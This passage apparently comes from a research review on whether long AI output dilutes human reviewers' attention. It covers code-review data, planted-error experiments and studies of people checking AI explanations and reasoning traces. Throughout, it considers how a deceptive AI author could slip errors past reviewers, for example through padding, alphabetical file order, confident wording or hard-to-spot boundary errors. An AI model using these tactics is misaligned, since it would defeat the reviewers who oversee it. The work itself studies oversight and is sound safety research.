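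Several companies report that code changes have grown since their developers began using AI. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. After the company set its target of doubling output, the changes labelled as AI-authored had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. Changes grew more in the team that *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI* describes, where the median went from 66 lines to 210 and the average from 232 to 817. The post cites SmartBear's study to argue that this growth harms review.

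At the software company Salesforce, the volume of code grew by about 30%, and changes regularly exceeded 1,000 lines. Time spent reviewing the largest changes levelled off or fell, which Salesforce took as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with them. This is close to what dilution requires, which is that reviewers' total attention stays fixed as the output gets longer. But some of the largest changes may have needed little reading, and review time doesn't measure how many errors were missed.

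Other records give only indirect evidence about reading time. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that smaller changes do not get accepted or merged sooner than larger ones. The time between submitting a change and merging it includes hours or days of waiting, which could easily hide a difference in how long reviewers spend reading small and large changes.

Graphite, another seller of code review tools, reports that reviewers requested changes on 2% of pull requests with under 50 lines and 9.4% of those with 1,001 to 2,000 lines. If every 50 lines had a 2% chance of drawing a change request, a 1,000-line pull request would draw at least one about 33% of the time. The actual increase is much smaller, perhaps because reviewers look less closely at each line of a large change, or because large changes have fewer faults per line. Graphite found that the rate dips above 5,000 lines,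 and suggests that migrations, which move code from one system to another, may be the reason. Its data include only merged pull requests, so they leave out any that reviewers rejected for being too long.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

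The company coped mostly by letting software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%.

These figures suggest that each reviewer had a roughly fixed amount of attention. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the share with comments fell from 39% to 21%, so reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests per month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If the median size is representative, the number of lines awaiting review grew more than fivefold.

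An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. He and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for size, AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month and took about 20% longer from first review to merge, which suggests that reviewers did not simply approve them. These changes did not go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by contrast, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

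The evidence on whether people review AI-written changes to open-source software is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 GitHub repositories of AI research and development code. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI involvement, and the share for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have caused it. For accounts they call fleet operators, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review.

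Where people approve changes unread, a deceptive model would not need length to hide an error.

AI tools may help reviewers decide where to look. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes to focus on. But the study found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling the extra volume.

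### What flat revert rates can show

If human reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied were missing many more errors, one sign might be a rise in *reverts*, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly stable.

The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious failures, because developers would probably have reverted more of the new code if a large share of it had broken the product. The rate could also have stayed flat because tests and automated reviewers caught what people no longer caught, or because human reviewers had never caught many errors of this kind.

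Revert data are much weaker evidence about silent defects. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. If the refund program wrongly refuses a customer on day 30, the customer might not complain. Even after a complaint, a developer would probably correct the faulty line rather than revert all 800.

He and colleagues therefore also looked for bug fixes in the 7 and 14 days after an AI-authored change. Its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But a silent defect can easily last longer than two weeks, and someone other than the author may fix it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that the company may have applied the AI label to safer changes.

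In their data, AI-authored changes were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier work. This figure does not measure how often developers later undid the AI-authored changes themselves.

### Company reports

Programmers usually want reviewers to find their mistakes. Managers reporting on a bad year may want investors to overlook some details, so company reports offer better evidence than code review records on whether authors use length to hide things.

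Li (2008), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, measured the length of companies' annual reports and their reading difficulty, using the Fog index, which rises with sentence length and the share of long words. Companies with lower earnings published reports that were longer and harder to read. Among profitable companies, those with easier-to-read reports tended to have profits that lasted longer.

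Managers may have been burying bad news, but an honest manager might also write a longer report after a bad year because there is more to explain, such as factory closures, a lost lawsuit or asset write-downs. Li's result concerns what companies wrote, so it doesn't show whether investors missed anything because of it.

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate obfuscation from useful information in the conference calls where managers discuss quarterly results with financial analysts. Analysts have little reason to obscure a company's business, so when they use complicated language, the subject is probably complicated. The researchers used the analysts' language to estimate how much of the complexity in the managers' language came from the subject, and treated the rest as obfuscation.

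Information asymmetry, the gap between what better-informed and worse-informed investors know, was smaller when managers' language had more of the informative complexity and larger when it had more of the complexity that the subject did not explain. This supports the view that complicated language can inform readers or make it harder for them to understand, depending on the kind of complexity. It does not prove intent, because a manager who rambles out of habit would also score high on obfuscation. The study measured the complexity of language, so it is only indirect evidence about length.

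Its method could still help a reviewer judge whether an AI output is longer than necessary. If three independently written programs for the same refund rule each take about 40 lines and a fourth takes 800, the reviewer can ask what the extra 760 lines are for. The comparison would fail if all four programs came from models with the same habit of padding.

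## Experiments with errors planted in human-written work

Experiments with planted errors can measure a detection rate, which code review records and company reports can't provide. But most use texts of a single length, so they don't measure how length affects that rate.

### The same mistake in a small change and a large one

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) varied the length of the code under review. Fifty software developers, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed one small code change and two large ones from an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. The three changes contained 22 errors in total, most of them planted.

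To make the results comparable, the researchers planted the same kind of mistake in a small and a large code change. In the small change, one part of the program passes the old and new positions of a column in the wrong order. Neither the line that sends the two values nor the line that receives them looks wrong on its own, so a reviewer has to compare the two. Reviewers saw 31 lines in the small change, and 38 of the 50 developers (76%) found the swap. In the large change, they saw 490 lines containing two such swaps. Nineteen developers (38%) found one and 16 (32%) found the other.

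The developers had no time limit. They spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the small change and 23.9 minutes on the large one, which was 16 times as long. Time per line fell from about 16 seconds to 3. Under the detection formula from search theory, this drop would cut the detection rate from 76% to about 22%. The developers' actual detection rate on the large change was higher, perhaps because it included a lot of code that had only been moved and needed little reading.

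This is fairly good evidence that reviewers who set their own pace don't add enough time to make up for extra length. But the large change also had almost five times as many paths through its code, so Baum and colleagues treat size and complexity together rather than separating their effects. They also checked whether the drop was bigger for developers with less working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it). A bigger drop would have suggested mental overload, but they found no significant difference and could not tell overload from a decision to make less effort.

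The small change always came first, but tiredness probably explains little of the drop, since developers detected the swaps about as often whether the 490-line change came second or third. Another 37 developers gave up during the large reviews. On average they had done worse on the small change, so the detection rates are probably too high for developers in general. The researchers told everyone to mark anything suspicious, even if unsure, but reported no false-alarm rate, so developers may have marked fewer things in the longer change, whether correct or not.

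Forty-five of the developers took a memory test. Those with higher scores found somewhat more of the errors that require combining several parts of the code, with a rank correlation of 0.24. For other errors, the correlation was almost exactly zero. This fits the search model's prediction that length most reduces detection of errors that involve two distant passages. But the correlation is small, and time spent reviewing was a stronger predictor. Each additional 15 minutes was associated with about one more error found, although developers who took longer may also have been more motivated.

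Baum and colleagues also showed the parts of the large changes in different orders, some with related code together and some with it scattered. In one comparison, reviewers found a median of 8.7 errors per hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse, but there were only 18 participants and the difference was not statistically significant. In another, the better order had the higher median but the lower mean. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, so the experiment does not show whether order matters.

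### Errors in later files

If reviewers run short of time or energy, they should miss more errors near the end of a text than near the start. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues tested this in *First Come First Served* (2022) with a code change that covered five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. They planted one error in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the 106 participants. The participants had no time limit and did not know that the researchers had planted errors.

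One of the errors closely resembles the one in the refund program. The documentation promises a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gives it only to those above level 2. When the error was in the first file, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last file. Fregnan and colleagues describe this as 64% lower odds, where the odds are the chance of finding the error divided by the chance of missing it.

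The other error was a missing "break" statement, which made the program overcharge British customers for shipping. Participants found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers can spot a missing break without understanding the program because the pattern is familiar, while the discount error requires comparing the code with its documentation. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to show that position affects the two errors differently. The results for the missing break are compatible with no effect, and also with an effect as large as the one for the discount error.

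Every participant reviewed the same five files, so the experiment does not directly test the effect of length, and it does not report false alarms. It does support one part of the explanation for dilution, that reviewers spread their attention unevenly even over about 250 lines. On average, the first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Reviewers also seem largely unaware of this, since 73% said afterwards that position had not affected whether they found the discount error.

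The same pattern appears in real projects. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that later files received fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. In slides on earlier research, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in order. GitHub and similar tools show files alphabetically, so an author who chooses the file names can influence what reviewers read last.

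In field data, later files were only slightly more likely than earlier ones to have missed bugs, a smaller difference than reviewers' neglect of later files would suggest. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in *Does Order Matter?*. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those in 30th. The correlation between position and missed bugs was close to zero (0.022).

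The number of files had no simple effect either. The share with missed bugs was over 60% in pull requests of two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and over 59% in those with more than 20. If longer changes hid more bugs, the share should have risen steadily. But the measure is crude. More than half of all files are labeled as buggy, and a later fix may concern code that the earlier reviewers never saw. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are uncertain. The weak result could therefore mean that position matters little in practice, or that the labels are too noisy to show an effect.

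Comments show a clearer pattern. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce them by about 60%. Reviewers seem to give each file less visible attention as changes grow. But files with comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix, perhaps because reviewers comment most on code that is difficult or controversial.

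### Tiredness over a long session

Developers in Baum and colleagues' experiment reviewed large changes in random order. They spent an average of 30 minutes on the first and 21 on the second, and found an average of 3.7 errors in the first and 3.0 in the second. Dividing these averages gives about 7.4 errors per hour in the first review and 8.6 in the second.

So the developers found fewer errors mainly because they stopped sooner, and there is no sign that they searched less well while they were reading. Growing familiarity with the program may have hidden some loss of concentration. Motivation probably mattered too, because the drop in time was smaller among developers who took part at their company, in a quiet room, than among those online. The median session lasted 84 minutes, about the longest that SmartBear advises reviewing without a break, so the experiment gives little idea of what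 happens after several hours.

It makes little difference to an author hiding an error whether reviewers lose concentration or stop reading. A reviewer who stops at line 600 will miss an error on line 640, however alert they were until then.

### Journal reviewers and spreadsheets

Journal reviewers are experts who often spend around two hours on a paper, but they still miss most planted errors. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee and colleagues, 1998), researchers modified a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers for a general medical journal. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two weaknesses each. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference. Reviewers who did not know they were in a study did about as well as the others.

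*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article on scientific publishing, the researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers read each one. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

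The major error that reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. So most reviewers who did not recommend rejection missed even this error, or at least did not report it. The low averages partly overstate the problem, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may see no point in listing the rest.

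Training helped only a little. According to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, reviewers who took a short training course found significantly more major errors afterwards than those who did not, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. All the papers contained major errors, so the trial can't show whether training would also have led reviewers to reject more sound papers.

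Training did not change how long reviewers spent either. In the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes with training and 109 without. The review pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied widely between trials.

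Neither experiment varied the length of the papers or gave reviewers a fixed amount of time. Reviewers could therefore have missed errors because they paid too little attention to each page, or because they would not have recognised the errors however long they looked. Both experiments counted only the inserted errors that reviewers found, not any mistaken criticisms of sound passages.

People checking spreadsheets also miss many errors when they have reason to be careful. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Panko took steps to keep them from rushing, but individuals found only 63% of the errors. Panko had earlier cited experiments in which people inspecting programs caught about half of the errors. All the students had the same spreadsheet, so the study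 doesn't test the effect of length either, and its abstract gives no false-alarm rate.

Students checked the spreadsheets for wrong formulas, while medical reviewers checked the papers for flaws in a clinical trial. Because both the errors and the checkers differed, these figures don't establish that the papers' greater length made errors harder to find.

### When errors are rare

A reviewer who reads hundreds of correct lines may come to expect the next one to be correct too. Research on visual search suggests that such expectations can make people miss things they would otherwise find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, partly transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, a difference psychologists call the prevalence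 effect.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes research by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers among their normal clinical cases, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. Since the cancers were the same, harder images can't explain the difference.

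Some kinds of target can also be rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had much less practice with the rare items, which may explain part of the gap.

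People may miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner, as a sensible reviewer in the search model does when an error seems unlikely. Wolfe and colleagues' participants decided much faster that a display contained no tool when tools were rare. But later research also found that people need more evidence before they report a rare target. A reviewer affected in this way might notice something odd and dismiss it, which would reduce both false alarms and the number of errors caught.

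Some misses may be simple slips. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people often pressed the "nothing there" key too quickly and realized their mistake at once. Letting them correct their last answer greatly reduced the misses. This result seems to depend on the task, though, because in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the prevalence effect persisted even when people could correct their answers.

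A program's length may affect how rare an error seems to the reviewer. One wrong line is 2.5% of a 40-line program but only 0.125% of an 800-line program. If reviewers judge line by line, padding makes errors rarer and could make reviewers less alert, as well as leaving them less time per line. If they instead form one expectation about the whole program, their alertness would depend on the share of programs that contain an error, which padding doesn't change. The visual search experiments can't settle this, because participants made a separate decision about each display.

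Some of the drop in detection in the code review experiments might also come from errors being rarer in the large change. Baum and colleagues' small change contained three errors in 31 lines, while the large one contained nine in 490, so errors were about five times as dense in the small change. Even the large change was unusually faulty compared with normal work. One participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". If the prevalence effect applies to code, these experiments probably overestimate how many errors reviewers catch in their jobs.

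It may not apply in the same way. Someone searching for a tool or a tumour knows roughly what it looks like and can often recognise it at a glance. The refund program's "fewer than 30 days" looks normal, and a reviewer can recognise it as an error only if they know that the shop accepts returns on day 30. A reviewer also learns things from each passage that help with later ones, which is much less true of a series of X-ray images. A reviewer trying to understand how refunds work might notice the contradiction without expecting any error. The slips that Fleck and Mitroff observed also seem less relevant to a review that lasts half an hour than to a decision that takes seconds.

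The tendency to stop early is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on what the target looks like. A direct test would give reviewers programs of different lengths, vary the share that contain an error, and include enough correct programs to count false alarms.

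## Experiments on people checking short AI explanations

Researchers have also planted errors in explanations and programs that language models wrote. Most of the explanations take about a minute to read, so people rarely run out of time before reaching the error. These experiments can still show whether a few extra sentences change how people judge an answer, and how many errors people miss in short texts.

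### Explanations of different lengths

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested length most directly. They asked 24 professionals to judge whether each of 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a well-known critical thinking test was correct. One question asks whether a statement about free speech and democracy depends on a particular unstated assumption. Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis and then a conclusion of yes or no. Eight of the answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged.

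The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. The researchers divided them into three groups by length and estimated how often people judged them correctly. The table restates their estimates as detection and false-alarm rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected (detection rate) | Correct answers rejected (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% (15–47%) |
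| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% (12–28%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% (7–46%) |

The detection rate was lowest for the short answers. If dilution had caused these differences, the rate should have fallen steadily as the answers got longer. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may give readers enough structure to follow the reasoning without overwhelming them.

The evidence for this is weak. Each of the three groups had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so one or two unusually hard questions could have produced the whole pattern. Each question had an answer of only one length, so the researchers could not compare short and long versions of the same error. The intervals for medium and long answers overlap, and they may be too narrow, because the analysis accounted for differences between questions but apparently not between people. Participants also rejected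 short correct answers about as often as short wrong ones, which suggests that the short group happened to include confusing questions.

The experiment is an even weaker test of dilution, because the error was always in the conclusion. A reader could find it by comparing the last line with the analysis, however long the analysis was. Many participants noticed such a mismatch, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". The researchers also did not limit or measure reading time. They propose a follow-up that presents the same content in about 50, 100 and 150 words, but a test of dilution would need much longer texts, with the error in one of the steps.

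Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their design isolated the effect of length better, because different participants saw the same answer with explanations of different lengths. In this part of the research, 179 people each judged 40 answers. Some answers came with an explanation of the model's usual length, some with an explanation in as few words as possible, and some with only a statement of how sure the model was, typically nine words long. Participants were least confident when they saw only the statement and most confident when they saw the usual-length explanations.

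The researchers measured how well participants told right answers from wrong ones as the chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

A reviewer who approves every answer above a certain level of confidence would therefore approve more answers, both wrong and correct, when explanations are long. This suggests that longer explanations make answers more persuasive, rather than making errors harder to find among the extra text.

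The task was also very hard because most participants lacked expert knowledge of the subjects in the multiple-choice questions, so they had little to check an explanation against. The researchers had also made the model sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure regardless of whether its answer was right, which probably made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. When other participants saw the models' normal explanations, the figure was about 59% to 60%. It was much higher, at 75% to 78%, for the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers might be wrong that was missing from the explanations. In a UC Irvine (2025) article on the research, Steyvers says that developers could train models to give explanations that help users judge how uncertain an answer is.

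Explanations may be more useful when readers can check the reasoning themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission exam, which tests reasoning more than specialist knowledge. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time. People who saw only those answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while people who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw these explanations still chose the right answer 47.5% of the time, the best result among the four kinds of help tested.

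The added text helped people catch errors, though they were still wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. But the experiment compared having an explanation with having none, so it doesn't show whether a longer explanation would have helped more.

Reading for longer doesn't always mean checking more carefully. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people take longer to decide and rely more on the AI's predictions, but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they read persuasive explanations than when they read neutral ones or saw only the prediction. So a company that tracks how long its reviewers spend on each piece of AI work could mistake time spent agreeing with the AI for careful review.

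### The same steps in a different layout

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of displaying the same reasoning on a screen. In the study, 125 undergraduates checked solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. A correct solution converts the sides to 5 feet and 10 feet and multiplies them to get 50. A solution with a planted error might convert the shorter side to 6 feet instead.

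Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps each, without a time limit. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different type of planted error. Students who rejected a solution also had to say which step was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four layouts.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average seconds per solution |
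|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines resembling a program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph of connected steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students who saw plain text did significantly worse than each of the other groups at judging the solutions and at finding the faulty step. They also took slightly longer, but no difference in time between two layouts was statistically significant. The paper reports identical overall test results for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying error, so the comparisons between pairs are a better guide.

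The share of correct verdicts can be misleading because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. From these scores, we can calculate that students with plain text caught between 71% of the planted errors, if they all accepted the one correct solution, and 82%, if they all rejected it. For students with the graph, the range is 84% to 95%.

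The graph therefore helped students catch more errors, although it may also have caused more false alarms. The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because a student guessing among four to seven steps would be right at most a quarter of the time.

The number of steps can't explain the difference, since it was similar in every group. The three new layouts put more on the screen, adding a summary of the problem and a colour for each quantity. The experiment doesn't show which of these features helped. In terms of the search model, they may have let students check each step faster, or made students more likely to recognise a mistake when they looked at it. Either way, an AI model that chooses its own layout could make an error harder to find without making its explanation longer.

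Reviewers can miss even simple errors in a short text. University students who checked school mathematics in plain text, with as much time as they wanted, missed between 18% and 29% of the planted errors.

### One explanation with one error

People missed more errors in an experiment on moral questions in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Each of 800 online workers saw only one example, so tiredness from earlier examples could not affect the results. The example included a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The worker then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

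Some of the explanations had no planted error, and the others had one of three kinds. The researchers created omissions by deleting an important step, contradictions by rewriting a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one, and hallucinations by adding a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

Workers reported an error in 39% of the explanations with an omission, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with a hallucination. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none. The detection rate for omissions was only 24 percentage points above this false-alarm rate. The researchers made omissions by deleting a sentence, so the errors that workers caught least often were in shortened explanations.

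The 39% figure may underestimate how many omissions people noticed. Someone could see that a step was missing and still answer "no" when asked about a factual or logical error, especially if the step seemed too obvious to state. Park and colleagues found something similar when they had a language model check the same kind of explanation. It caught 31% of the omissions when given the workers' wording and 79% when the researchers also defined the three kinds of error, with no increase in false alarms. Workers might also have done better with those definitions, but the experiment didn't test this.

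Workers were also less critical when the model reached an acceptable verdict, meaning one that matched the moral label in the dataset. They caught 55% of contradictions when the verdict matched and 82% when it did not, but false alarms also rose, from 4% to 27%. Detection was therefore about 50 percentage points above false alarms in both cases. Workers who disliked the verdict were more suspicious of all the reasoning and only slightly better at telling flawed from sound. A deceptive author could exploit this by placing an error in an argument for a conclusion the reader already accepts.

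People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who read a clean explanation (an average of 3.1 versus 3.2 on a seven-point scale), and more than people who caught the error (2.0). These are only associations, because people who trusted the model from the start may have looked less carefully.

Confident wording made people report fewer errors, though the explanations stayed almost the same length. Workers reported errors in 50% of explanations with cautious words such as "might", 47% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident words such as "definitely". The difference between neutral and confident wording was statistically significant in the researchers' model.

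This does not necessarily mean that confident wording hides errors specifically. The three figures average 46%, well below the average detection rate of 58% across the three kinds of planted error, so the figures appear to include clean explanations. Part of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms. If so, confident wording makes people more willing to accept whatever they read, much as longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

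Park and colleagues chose moral questions partly because readers cannot easily verify the answers and often have their own opinions. They describe moral questions as a worst case for checking, so the miss rates may be lower in subjects with clearer answers.

### Silent defects in single functions

People also miss many errors in short programs, where it is much clearer whether an answer is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent, an AI system that edits a program directly when a user asks for a change. Each task used one Python function, such as one that merges overlapping classes in a timetable or adds up customers' bills.

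Each participant did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a silent defect in two and failed visibly in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it in, and the researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

The silent defects passed the checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 (39%), and noticed four others but failed to fix them. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified the visible failures but give no detection rate for them. Such a rate would mean little, because in those cases the checks failed, a comment pointed out the problem, and participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on.

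| Silent defect | Found and fixed | Average confidence in the solution, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merges two classes when one starts exactly as the other ends | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Drops members from the roster when they attend a second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Keeps a machine's first listed reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
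| Treats tags such as "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The defect people caught least often is almost the same as the one in the refund program. The code checks whether one class starts "at or before" the time another ends, when it should check only for "before", so it goes wrong only when the two times are equal.

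The wide range of detection rates suggests that the choice of error can matter more than length. Replacing the refund error with the timetable error would cut detection from 75% to 8%. Under the search model's formula, an author who kept the refund error would have to make the program about 16 times as long to get the same drop from a reviewer with a fixed amount of time. The comparison is rough, because only about a dozen people saw each error and the tasks differed in other ways. Still, a deceptive author who can find an error as hard to spot as the timetable one has little need to make the program longer.

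Participants usually didn't realise they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether their approval is reliable. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for defects they missed.

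The records also show why people failed. In six of the 43 cases, they relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they tested a specific requirement unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant, and in the last four they noticed the defect but failed to fix it.

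More time would probably not have helped much when people did only general checks, unless they had used it to test something more specific. Running the supplied example again gives the same reassuring result. The search model's basic formula does not account for this, because it assumes that a reviewer who looks at the right line will recognise the error. For silent defects, the reviewer may also have to think of a case that the code handles wrongly, such as two classes with no gap between them.

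Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This fits the idea that more time helps people catch defects, but the longer average includes time spent fixing the defect. Skill probably mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

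People did better after learning that they had made mistakes. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and participants recognised it more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and so may expecting errors. One participant said that the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The latter explanation would fit the research on rare targets, in which people find more targets when they expect them.

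A visible failure may have a similar effect, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came immediately after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because those 11 tasks came from six people. Overall, participants also caught silent defects about equally often before and after seeing a visible failure. If the effect is real, even one piece of correct work could make a reviewer less alert to the next error.

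## People checking long reasoning traces and proofs

Models' reasoning traces on hard questions are often much longer than the explanations in these experiments. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 traces on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic for the DeltaBench dataset. The traces averaged 4,418 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Someone with the ten minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed their student programmers would probably not have time to read a trace of that length even once.

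### What a long trace looks like

In a long reasoning trace, a model may try one approach, abandon it for another, and go back to check something it wrote much earlier. DeltaBench's annotators judged 27% of the sections in these traces redundant. About 68% of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work did not lead it to the right answer.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) split 13 of the traces into 2,030 sentences, about 156 per trace. Only 1,171 of the sentences made a checkable claim. A reader can skip the others, which were remarks such as "Let us consider this approach", but still has about 90 claims per trace to check.

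Some claims depend on much earlier ones. In one trace that Chen and colleagues describe, a model answering a question about the 1977 baseball season gives a player's statistics and marks them as uncertain. Later steps treat the same statistics as established fact, without new evidence. A reader who checks only the last few steps would miss the earlier uncertainty.

Many users never see the full trace. In March 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the reasoning itself. A summary is quicker to read, but it may leave out a step that contains an error.

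### Errors that the model corrects

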